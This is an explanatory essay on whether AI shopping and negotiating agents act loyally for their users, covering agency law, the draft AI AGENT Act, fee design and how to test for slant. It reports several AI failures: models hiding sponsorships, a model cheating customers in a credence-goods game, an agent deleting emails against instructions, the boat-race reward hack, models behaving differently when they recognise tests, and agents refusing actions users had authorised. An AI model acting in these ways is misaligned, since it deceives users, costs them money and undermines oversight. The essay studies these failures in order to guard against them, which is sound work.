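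No real person's budget was at stake, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a certain price, and the second model may have inferred the stereotype they had in mind. Real consultants differ in what they will spend on headphones. To take advantage, a seller would also need to be able to charge customers different prices. But telling an agent to keep quiet is clearly not enough. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an anonymous intermediary or varying the user's profile. Both would make the agent's choices less personalized.

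Trials with real users are rarer. Liu cites two pilots at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which agents traded for employees. Model quality affected the prices people got, and in one pilot the users with worse agents did not notice. That makes AI negotiation a credence good, at least for people who never see what a better agent would have achieved.

### What does an AI agent owe its user in law?

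*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that under American law, everything a human agent does in that role must be for the client's benefit. An agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000 may not charge the client $10,000 and keep the difference. The agent must also stay within the client's instructions. If the client allows $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the other $50.

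Suppose a user asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai say a human who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The AI agent probably hasn't breached any duty, because American law, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and an instrument can't owe duties or pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on the provider, because an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, and users don't control providers that way. British car buyers faced a similar problem when the Supreme Court held that the dealers who arranged their loans owed them no duty of loyalty.

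Other laws offer some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its guidelines also require anyone who endorses a product to disclose ties that could affect the endorsement's credibility. So far, its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product can do. In the flight test, the models left out a sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. This might count as deception, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think it is unclear how regulators will apply the rules to agents.

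The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would directly create a duty to users. It was before the commerce committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The June discussion draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would forbid an agent from acting in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It would also ban actions that cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's reasonable expectations. Agents would have to keep records of what they did and show them to the user on request. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

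Read literally, the first prohibition does not cover a provider's commissions, because the draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software and its provider as a separate entity, and software does not benefit from a commission. A court might read the words more broadly or rely on the ban on foreseeable harm, but a provider's lawyers could argue that the prohibition does not apply.

The draft deals better with small individual losses. If an agent costs a million users $2 each, none of them is likely to sue, but the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers a month would also have to admit registered outside agents on the same terms as human users, which seems incompatible with Amazon's current policy. Like the draft, the bill doesn't specify when an agent's purchase binds its user. Someone who asks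 for "a good hotel in New York" may not know who bears the loss if the agent books a much more expensive one than they expected.

### Should providers be fiduciaries?

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on providers for the tasks users delegate, starting with health and finance. Providers would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering that materially harms users, use the data only for the task unless the user consents to more, and ask permission before high-stakes actions. Erickson (2026) argues similarly in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a company that designs a chatbot to seem like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's obligations.

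One objection is that people don't expect loyalty from tools, and an agent is a tool. Erickson replies that an agent, unlike a hammer, gives advice, and that the duty would fall on the company anyway. Another objection is that a loyal agent might become overbearing and, for example, refuse to help an adult choose a vape. Erickson thinks the agent should warn the user and then answer, but admits that drawing the line will be difficult.

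Providers may also say that they can't guarantee loyalty because they don't fully understand their models. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that this would be a reason not to release the agents. That goes too far, since no firm can guarantee the loyalty of its human staff either. A fiduciary rule can require reasonable measures instead of a guarantee. The draft bill does this, and it holds providers responsible for a pattern of violations.

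Supporters of a duty disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Erickson would let a provider disclose a conflict of interest instead of removing it. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would accept agents that serve a company, so long as users understand this. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure useful but insufficient, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. The experiments with human advisers favour this last view, at least where the adviser still has the conflict and the client has nobody else to ask.

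A strict duty would mainly burden agents funded by advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. People who won't pay for a subscription might then get a worse agent or none, just as some small savers in Britain lost their advisers after the commission ban.

A rule against self-dealing also leaves the used-car owner without a remedy, because only the buyer profited from the leak. The draft bill covers such cases separately, by requiring the care and skill of "an ordinarily prudent person". A prudent person would not tell a buyer the seller's lowest price, so an agent that did so would probably fall short. The standard is harder to apply to the agent shopping for headphones, which revealed its user's budget by asking sensible questions that a prudent human shopper would also have asked.

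## What does the human evidence predict about AI agents, and how can it be tested?

Most of the human agents in the earlier studies gained by acting against their clients. The bond broker kept part of the fee, and the taxi driver kept the extra fare. But the AI agent that revealed its user's budget by asking sensible questions had nothing to gain from it. Before using the human evidence to predict what AI agents will do, we need to identify what, other than personal gain, leads them to act against their users' interests.

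### Where an AI agent's slant comes from

The provider's revenue can influence an AI agent through its instructions, as in the flight-booking test, or through its training. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies often try two versions of a product on different customers and keep the one that sells more. Yao Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart*, a proposed audit for AI travel agents, that a version that steers people to expensive products that don't suit them can do as well in such a trial as one that finds better matches. Suppose each version serves 1,000 shoppers. One sells 30 coats at $100, and the other sells 30 coats at $140 that are no warmer. With a 4% fee, the provider earns $120 from the first version and $168 from the second, so it keeps the second. Advisers who believed in expensive funds stayed in the Canadian market in much the same way.

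AI agents can also be biased without a fee. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests of AI agents that write software. When the software had to call a language model and the agent was free to choose a toolkit, Anthropic's Claude picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always picked OpenAI's. When told that the rival's toolkit was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. The preference may simply reflect the models' greater familiarity with their makers' tools, which would make it closer to honest error than to betrayal.

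Comparing providers won't separate these causes. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Anthropic has promised to keep adverts and paid placements out of Claude, while ChatGPT shows adverts to some users. But Claude and ChatGPT also differ in many other ways, just as estate agents on different contracts differ in more than their contracts.

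### Is an AI agent enough like a human one?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI systems with human agents, who have interests of their own and so need a reason to put the client first. An AI system earns no commission and gets its goal from its designer, so it should not need such a reason. The paper argues that conflicts still arise because designers can't specify everything that matters, just as no contract covers every contingency. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect them by going in circles without finishing the race.

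In their other example, someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The human evidence could therefore mislead in either direction. AI agents should be more loyal than brokers because they don't depend on commissions for a living, but less loyal because they have no conscience and no career to protect.

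Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write mainly about a system and its designer. A shopping agent also has a user, and an agent that does exactly what its provider wants can still cost the user money.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the same research to respond to Paul Christiano's scenario in which people gradually lose control to AI. Hanson objects that economists have not found smarter agents to be worse for their clients. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest losses. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch is probably not better off with less capable advisers. Agents are harder to manage when their information and actions are hidden, results are noisy, clients lack alternative agents, or agents can easily coordinate. AI shopping agents do well on some of these points and badly on others. A log can record everything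 they do, but the provider usually holds it, and millions of users may depend on copies of the same agent.

Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, doubt that principal-agent theory transfers to AI. The theory rarely covers clients who are less capable than their agents. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the client's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that the client knows everything the agent could do. Small changes in assumptions can reverse a result, so a finding about one kind of agent may not hold for another. But they also think that, because AI systems are easy to copy, competition between copies might limit how much agents can take for themselves. That would require rival providers, since two copies of Amazon's agent don't compete with each other.

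Hanson replied that they had overstated the claim, which was only that people who expect AI to be radically different should have to argue for that view. He added that one can attack any theory for its assumptions. Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, objected instead that the theory relies on courts and other institutions to enforce contracts, and very capable AI might escape them. One response to Armstrong proposed checking whether advisers historically deposed child monarchs more often than adult ones.

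Others are more confident about the comparison. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses both the economics and the law of agency to analyse AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals make the principal-agent framework the right one even for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

Much of this dispute concerns systems far more capable than the people they serve. For an agent that buys headphones, a court can still hold the provider liable. But Carlier and Davidson's warning about small changes in assumptions does apply, which is a reason to test each human finding separately on AI agents instead of accepting or rejecting the whole comparison.

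### Seven predictions

In the table, *slant* means the increase in how often an agent picks a worse product when its provider earns more from that product.

| Prediction | Human evidence | What to measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant grows with the pay gap | Boston advisers pushed active funds mainly on larger accounts | Share of worse picks as the commission on them rises from 1% to 20% | The share stays the same |
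| Slant is greater where users can't judge quality | Chicago agents' premium was largest on streets of dissimilar houses | Slant for identical goods at different prices, and for goods such as extended warranties | Slant is as large for the identical goods |
| Negotiators who get a small percentage settle early | Estate agents got higher prices for their own homes | Price accepted when the provider gets 1.5% of the gain, and when it gets all of it | The prices are the same |
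| Disclosure alone leaves choices unchanged | Clients warned of a conflict did no better in the coin-jar experiment | Share of users who buy the worse product, with and without a notice | The notice clearly lowers the share |
| Users who sound expert get less slant | Chinese doctors gave fewer antibiotics to patients who asked an informed question | Slant with and without one informed question in the request | Slant is the same or greater |
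| Some bad choices persist without pay | Canadian advisers bought expensive funds for themselves | Share of worse picks when no seller pays anything | Almost no worse picks |
| Slant outlasts the commission | Some advisers kept recommending a risky gamble after their bonus ended | Worse picks after the commission ends, in the same conversation and in a new one | The two conversations give the same result |

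The sixth prediction already has the most support. AI agents have leaked secrets, and the order of a list has affected their choices, without anyone paying for either.

Support for the pay-gap prediction is weak. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission, the estimated effect was positive for 16 of 22 models with reasoning and 12 of 19 without, but most estimates were small. The provider earns more from a higher commission, but the model doesn't, so the provider may write stronger instructions when the rate rises. Testing this would require tracking a live service before and after its fees change, because changing the commission in a prompt tests only the model.

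Early signs suggest that AI agents respond to what the other side can see. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), whose abstract appears in a comment on Hanson's post, reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, overrode their user's objectives in a simple shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to differences in information than GPT-4 did, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

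In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put AI experts in a game about credence goods. The customer has either a small or a large problem, and only the expert knows which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem, while a thorough one costs 6 and solves both. If the expert charges 7 to treat a large problem thoroughly, the expert earns 1 and the customer gains 3. If the expert charges 7 but gives the cheap treatment for that large problem, the expert earns 5 and the customer loses 7.

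In games between AI players, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently tried to cheat customers unless the rules made it liable for solving the problem. It cheated less when instructed to care about fairness or about the two sides' total payoff. This fits the view that an AI agent's slant depends heavily on its instructions, although the model is now two years old.

Erlei's results also complicate the prediction about disclosure. In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. When customers could see that choice, they favoured experts whose AI maximised the total payoff, and the market did much better. This improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden. Disclosure worked because customers had other experts to choose from, so a test of disclosure alone has to give every user the same agent and show the notice to only some of them.

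There is some evidence against the prediction about expert users, since models in the flight test recommended the sponsor more often to users from privileged backgrounds. But the occupations that suggested these users were educated also suggested they had money. A better test would keep the user's apparent wealth the same and change one sentence, for example by having the user mention that some airlines pay commissions.

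AI agents are less likely than estate agents to settle early, because another round of bargaining costs little. Suppose an AI agent is selling a bicycle. The buyer starts at $425, would pay up to $525 and closes a fifth of the remaining gap after each refusal, so successive refusals raise the offer by $20, $16, $12.80 and so on. If a round costs the provider 10 cents in computing and it gets 1.5% of the gain, the provider profits from a refusal only if the offer rises by more than $6.67. An agent that maximised the provider's profit would refuse five times and sell for $492. If the provider got the whole gain, the agent would use all ten rounds and sell for $512. Liu's negotiation test suits this comparison well because its scripted counterparty concedes by a fixed rule. An estate agent needs a far larger price increase to justify waiting, so an AI agent's client should lose much less from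 early settlement, unless the provider limits the number of rounds or tells the agent to close quickly.

The last prediction is based on how models generate answers. Each answer depends on the conversation so far, so an earlier recommendation can influence the next one even after the provider withdraws the commission. Starting a new conversation should remove the effect, but a human adviser can't start over without remembering the earlier recommendation.

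If none of the seven predictions were true, testing them all at the usual 5% level would still give about a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

### One test in full

In the simplest experiment, a researcher gives an agent the same shopping tasks with and without a commission on a worse product. Suppose two shops sell identical headphones, one for $80 with a two-year guarantee and the other for $95 with a one-year guarantee. The second offer is dominated, like JPMorgan's 9% bond, so the user's tastes can't justify choosing it. A good model would rarely choose the worse offer if it saw only these two, so the researcher mixes them with other listings and puts the delivery charges and guarantees on separate pages.

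The user asks for the best deal and authorises the agent to buy. In the control arm, the agent's instructions say that the provider earns $8 whichever shop gets the order. In the commission arm, they say that the provider earns $8 from the more expensive shop and nothing from the cheaper one. The instructions mention money in both arms but never tell the agent to favour anyone. A separate version could add such an instruction, as the flight test did, to measure its effect.

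The researcher randomises the order of the listings and which shop's name goes with the worse offer, so that position and brand don't affect the comparison. The listings carry no "sponsored" labels or endorsements, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents also respond to these, and not in the same way. The listings state every relevant feature, because research cited in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that changing a price can also change what a model assumes about features the listing leaves out.

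Suppose the agent picks the worse offer in 10% of control runs, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 15%. Two conventions determine the number of runs. A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the commission has no effect, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. They enter the formula as 1.96 and 0.84:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

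Here *n* is the number of runs in each arm, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per arm. The expected number of bad picks is then 68 without the commission and 102 with it. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the arms by about 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of more than 3.5 points counts as evidence of slant. If the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will exceed 3.5 points about four times in five.

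Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 runs per arm. The 284 visits in the Boston study, split evenly between two groups, could reliably have detected only a rise from 10% to about 22% or more.

The 680 runs must be independent. Running the headphone task 680 times would show only how the agent treats those headphones, so the researcher needs many different products and a new conversation each time. Both arms should also run during the same period, because providers change their models. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended sponsored flights 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original test. They think this is most likely because OpenAI had updated the model.

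A test should score the agent by the order it places, not by another model's reading of its answer. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the answers ran out of space and returned blanks, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7% instead of around 65%. In another case, the grader flagged the word "sponsoring" in the agent's hidden reasoning and wrongly recorded that the agent had told the user about the sponsorship.

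Running each task once in each arm and comparing the pairs can save many runs. If the commission turned 6% of picks from good to bad and 1% from bad to good, roughly 220 pairs would be enough. Yao Liu used this design to test commissions on holiday packages. A simulated traveller considered each package twice, once with a message from a model that knew it was selling for profit and once with a plain factual description. In 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points. In 270 pairs with a different model as the traveller, it changed eight decisions from no to yes and none from yes to no. If the message had no effect, changes would be equally likely in both directions, and all eight would go the same way only about once in 128 tries.

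That experiment does not isolate the effect of the commission, though. The plain description contained no sales language, so any sales pitch might have had the same effect. The packages were also borderline choices for the traveller, so 7.7 points is too high an estimate for ordinary bookings.

The share of bad picks doesn't show how much users lose. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures influence in money instead, by changing the price until the agent is equally likely to choose either product. If one of two otherwise equal offers pays a commission and costs $12 more, and the agent picks it half the time, the commission's influence is worth $12.

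Picking a sponsored product also isn't always a loss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) had people choose from e-books, a fifth of which were sponsored at random. According to Yao Liu's summary, people chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an AI promoted it in conversation and 22.4% of the time when they used ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering. But according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, when the researchers offered people $1 in place of their book, those who had talked to the AI were not clearly less willing to keep the book. Testing with a dominated product avoids this ambiguity, because the buyer had a better option.

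Even if the two arms produce the same result, a small slant is still possible. With 680 runs in each arm and 10% bad picks in both, the margin of error for the difference is about 3 percentage points. Across a million purchases, a 3-point slant would mean 30,000 more bad ones.

The result would also apply only to the model and instructions tested, and might not hold for the app people use. Outsiders can't switch an app's commission on and off, but they can ask the app for products that several shops sell at different prices and check whether it tends to recommend the shops that pay its provider. The app might recommend those shops for another reason, such as faster delivery, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. A provider could run the experiment on its own app.

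### Letting the agent buy for itself

Comparing estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales for clients helped to separate bad advice from ignorance. An AI agent has no sales of its own to compare, but a researcher can have it make the same purchase for different parties. It buys headphones for a user in one set of runs and for the provider's own staff in another, with the same stated needs and budget. In a third set, the researcher asks it which offer is better, with no buyer and no commission.

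Suppose the agent picks the worse offer in 15% of runs when choosing for users, but in only 4% when choosing for the provider and 4% when just asked which offer is better. The extra 11 points can't be due to ignorance, because identical copies of the model got the answer right. If all three rates were 15%, the cause would be error, as it mostly seems to have been with the Canadian fund advisers. This comparison is better controlled than the one in Chicago, where agents' houses may have been nicer than their clients'. In the closest existing experiment, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent acts for.

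The results of such a test are harder to interpret than those for people. An estate agent keeps the money from selling their own house, while the AI agent buys "for the provider" only because the prompt tells it to. A gap between its choices for the provider and for users would show that the model can choose better for users than it does, but not that it has interests of its own. The model might also assume that a company cares more than a person does about guarantees or delivery, so the prompt has to state those preferences in every case.

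### When a model recognises the test

All these tests could fail if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A headphone listing with an obviously bad offer, next to a sentence about commissions, looks like something a researcher wrote. If the model then picks the better offer in every run, the two arms will match and the own-account gap will disappear, regardless of what the model does for real customers.

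Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard tests of models' political bias partly measure how models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. A shopping test whose wording suggests that a consumer campaigner is asking might likewise get unusually loyal answers.

Human agents also change their behaviour when they expect a test, as the Chinese clinics did when they expected a mystery shopper. The doctors couldn't tell which patient was the shopper, so they had to treat real patients differently too. An AI agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

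Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by using requests written by real shoppers. Shoppers simulated by language models are poor substitutes. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a study of 31,865 real shopping sessions in which the best language model using prompts alone correctly predicted the shopper's next action only 12% of the time, and the models tended to buy more than people did.

Researchers can also vary how obvious the test is. If the slant is 2 points in a crude test, 5 in a realistic one and 7 in tasks copied from real sessions, the crude test was probably too easy to recognise as a test, and the true figure may be higher than 7. The same slant in all three would suggest that the measurement is accurate, unless the model detected that all three were tests. A provider can check for that by rerunning the agent on stored copies of real customers' requests, with their permission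 and with payment disabled, and comparing its choices with the original ones.

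## How should an AI agent that buys for someone be paid, built and checked?

If a provider runs the headphone test on its own agent and finds a slant, it can rewrite the agent's instructions. But as long as the provider earns more from some purchases than from others, it has a reason to let the slant return, so it makes sense to begin with the fee.

### What should a $1,000 discount earn the provider?

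An AI agent is buying a car with an asking price of $20,000 and could bargain the price down to $19,000. The table shows what its provider would earn under three kinds of fee.

| Fee | If the agent pays $20,000 | If the agent pays $19,000 | Provider's gain from bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% commission on the price | $400 | $380 | −$20 |
| Flat fee of $100 | $100 | $100 | Nothing |
| 20% of the savings | Nothing | $200 | $200 |

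If the provider earns a commission, bargaining for a good discount costs it only $20, which is too little to matter much. Differences between sellers' commissions matter more. If another dealer pays 3% on a car at the same price, the provider earns an extra $200 by sending the user there. American home buyers' agents had the same incentives.

Paying the provider a share of the savings rewards bargaining, but it also rewards choosing a seller with a high starting price. Suppose the provider's share is 20%. One dealer asks $23,000 for a car and will take $20,000, while another sells the same car at a fixed price of $19,500. The provider earns $600 if the agent haggles and nothing if it buys the cheaper car. Including the fee, haggling costs the user $20,600 instead of $19,500. The contract could instead measure savings from a price that neither the provider nor the seller controls, such as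 the average recent sale price of that model. If that average is $20,000, the provider earns $100 from the fixed-price car and nothing from the haggled one. The provider would still gain if the agent accepted worn tyres in return for a lower price, so this fee suits goods that are easy to compare, such as new cars and flights.

Under a flat fee, the provider loses nothing when the agent picks the cheapest seller or advises the user not to buy at all. Flat fees usually lead to low effort, but extra rounds of bargaining cost an AI agent's provider so little that it has hardly any reason to stop early. A flat fee therefore seems the best default, with a share of the savings as an option for large purchases where savings can be measured against a reliable benchmark.

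### Who would pay a flat fee?

A user who pays $10 a month ($120 a year) for an agent that saves them 3% must buy $4,000 of goods and services a year through it to break even. Many people will buy less than that. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions corporate sponsorship as another possible source of income, but a sponsor may want something in return.

A subscription removes the conflict only if the provider doesn't also take money from sellers, and OpenAI already shows adverts on one of its paid plans. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for a Stanford University project, surveyed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and paying for a higher tier generally gave customers more use of the product without adding to the provider's duties. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties of this kind,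 because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for what their clients tell them. Greenwood suggests that AI providers could offer similar terms to anyone at a higher price.

If an agent is free, someone other than the user pays for it, usually the sellers. The draft AI AGENT Act from the Office of Senator Mark Warner would let providers charge users but forbid them to use, share or keep users' data for advertising. A provider could still show everyone the same advert, but it probably could not use the fact that someone was shopping for a car to show them an advert for car insurance, even though insurers would presumably pay more for that. Providers could still legally offer free agents, but they would earn less from them.

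A company that offers a free buying agent could reduce its conflict of interest by charging every seller the same fee per order, say $2. It would then have no reason to prefer one paying shop to another. But it would still earn nothing if the user decided not to buy, and the agent might ignore shops that refused to pay.

### Ranking offers without knowing who pays

The provider can hide its fees from the model that ranks the offers, however those fees are set. One program would collect the offers and delete commissions, sponsorship labels and anything else that shows which sellers pay the provider. The model would rank what was left, and only the billing software would have access to what each sale earned.

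The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. In the flight-booking test, the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so a model that did not know who they were could not have favoured them. Human advisers who judged a product before learning about their commission also gave less biased advice. The main drawback is that the provider can no longer sell a higher place in the results, which may be its most valuable product.

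However, the company still knows about payments that are hidden from the model. If it keeps whichever version of the agent earns more, as in the coat example, the slant can return even if no model ever sees a commission. Managers would have to compare versions by what users paid for the same goods, not by revenue. They would also have to watch for criteria that favour paying sellers without naming them, as Apollo's preference for convenient departure times favoured United. The part of the agent that asks users what they want needs the same protection, because its questions can determine the result.

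A developer could instead let the model see the payments and train or instruct it to ignore them. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes an agent that would resist hidden kickbacks. Greenwood tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, under a written contract that forbade it to let sellers' payments influence its choices. It passed all three scenarios in which the issue came up, but this is very weak evidence, because a model that failed a third of the time would still pass all three about 30% of the time. Removing the payment information is safer than relying on the model to ignore it.

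### Keeping the user's limit from the seller

A negotiating agent has to know things that the seller should not find out. The easiest safeguard is a set of written rules. Li and Shi wrote seven after studying more than 50 failed conversations. One is to refuse without naming the secret, since "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history to share. Another is to keep public offers clear of the user's private limit. If the user would pay at most $19,500, the agent shouldn't offer $19,500.

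The rules cut failures from 25% to 12% for one model, Qwen3-32B, but made no clear difference across the nine models that had done well without them. The three models that already refused too much got worse. The rules also led an agent to treat its own user as the stranger they were meant to guard against. In a test designed to provoke this error, the agent wrongly refused the user's requests in 9 of 12 conversations. Labelling each message with who would read the reply reduced that to 3 of 12.

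Training has worked better. The small models that Huang and colleagues trained against a secret-guessing opponent wrote several replies to each message. Each reply got the score

*U* − 0.5*L*

where *U* is progress on the task and *L* is the leakage score, both between 0 and 1. A reply that achieves everything and reveals everything scores 0.5. One that makes two thirds of the possible progress and reveals nothing scores 0.67, while a flat refusal scores zero, so the model can't do well just by keeping quiet. Training made the model more likely to write replies that scored above the average for their group.

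Huang and colleagues also trained the models to resist made-up endorsements and false urgency. The table compares both results with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as released.

| Model | Secrets revealed | Progress on the task | Right choice despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
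| Marin-8B, before and after | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 65% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 66% | 88% |

After training, these small models kept secrets about as well as the far larger ones, but manipulation still misled them more often. When a different model played the other side, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 80% of the improvement in secrecy. The step in which the opponent guesses the secrets seems to matter, because leakage was about 23 points higher without it. Most of the remaining leaks happened when an agent made a reasonable request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

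The trained Qwen3-4B is some evidence against Li and Shi's view that leaking less means refusing more. On Li and Shi's test, training reduced its rate of wrongful refusals from 42% to 11% and its leaks slightly, from 12% to 10%. That is about as good as the nine better models in their study. Nearly all of the gain on this independent test came from fewer refusals, so the large drop in leaks may depend partly on the kind of conversation the model trained on.

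A stricter design would withhold the limit from the model that writes to the seller. A simple program would check each offer against the limit and return only yes or no. The agent then couldn't state the figure, but it could still reveal a rough budget through its questions, as the headphone shopper did. It would also bargain less well if it couldn't tell whether a deal was possible. Sharing the budget can sometimes help the user, since a dealer who knows it can suggest a car that fits, so users should be able to choose which facts to share.

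### Spending limits and permission

Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A spending limit enforced outside the model would have stopped it. Telling the model to stay under a limit might not have been enough, because agents sometimes ignore instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, and it deleted them anyway. A payment card that works only once, at one shop and for no more than $10, limits spending even if the model ignores its instructions.

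Greenwood's prototype puts the user's permissions in a file that lists spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and how much the agent may do alone. Agents now typically log in as the user, so a shop can't tell when one exceeds its permissions. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry digital credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task, so that a shop could check who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. The US standards institute, NIST, began work on agent standards in February 2026, and the draft AI AGENT Act would have it develop standards for such credentials. But Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft wouldn't force providers to adopt those standards.

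Asking for permission takes up the user's time. GPT-4o mini gave users a chance to confirm in all 47 of Greenwood's scenarios, but a grading model flagged problems in 7 of the 40 consumer ones. A recurring problem was that the agent refused to take actions the user had already authorised. Most people may prefer to approve purchases for now. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research in which people were comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not ready to let it control their money.

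The agent could ask for approval only when a purchase is expensive or hard to undo, such as a non-refundable flight. Riedl and Desai note that a bank can often reverse a card payment if the agent exceeded its authority, so smaller mistakes need not be permanent. But asking for approval does little to stop the agent from steering the buyer, so the request should also show the best alternative the agent rejected.

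### Recording what the agent rejected

The draft bill requires records of the actions an agent takes, but not of the options it rejects. If an agent paid $450 for an item it had also found at $425, its provider could argue that a record of the purchase was enough. A more useful log would list every offer the agent found, with its full price, delivery date and guarantee, and what the provider would have earned from it. An auditor could then count how often the agent passed over a cheaper but otherwise identical offer, and check whether the provider made more money when that happened.

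Such a log is sensitive because it shows what people buy and what they can afford. The draft would let users have their records deleted, but they would then lose the evidence for a complaint. Providers could keep the log on the user's own device and send auditors only the totals, but then somebody would have to check the totals.

Logs also can't show offers that the agent never looked for. If it searches only shops that pay, the record will show it choosing the best offer from a poor list. The reasons a model gives for its choice aren't a reliable check either, because they can all be true and still leave out the fact that matters. After Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence it cited supported 99% of its individual reasons, but it still made the wrong choice 29% of the time.

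### Asking another company's agent

An agent from a different provider can search where the original one did not. If each agent picks a bad offer 15% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pick a bad offer on only about 2% of purchases, and when they disagree, the user knows to look more closely. If the same sellers pay both providers, or both models learned the same errors from similar training data, the agents may make mistakes on the same purchases, and the second opinion adds little.

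Li and Shi's work gives some idea of how far one model can check another. Three models that graded conversations agreed on all 60 clear-cut cases. On borderline conversations from a small trained model, two of them agreed barely more often than chance. Further training reduced failures from 48 to 39 out of 108 by one model's grades, but only from 43 to 41 by the other's. A second agent should therefore be good at spotting an overpriced car, but less reliable at judging whether a more expensive one is worth it.

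Having a second agent search costs almost nothing compared with the possible saving on a $20,000 car, but it is probably not worth the delay for a box of eggs. The second agent should get the user's original request without seeing the first agent's choice, which might influence its own. Using a second agent also reduces privacy, because another company learns what the user wants. And the second agent can't check prices at shops that block outside agents, as Amazon does.

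### Mystery shoppers and certificates

Few users will read logs or pay for second opinions, so someone else has to check for them. Consumer groups could send identical requests to every major agent each month, using accounts with different histories, and publish what each agent chose. At an assumed 50 cents a run, the 1,360 runs in the headphone test would cost $680, which is cheap enough to repeat whenever a provider changes its model or fees.

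Publicity about hidden software practices can change what companies do. In late 2025, a report by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union exposed secret pricing experiments at the grocery delivery company Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks* says Instacart dropped the practice after a public backlash and the report helped prompt at least 40 bills in 24 states. Groundwork is describing its own success, and the case involved a seller's prices rather than a shopping agent. Consumer Reports plans to build prototype agents and test ways of measuring loyalty. Its *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* says it and the GliaNet Alliance, which has a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries, have discussed how to create market pressure for loyal agents.

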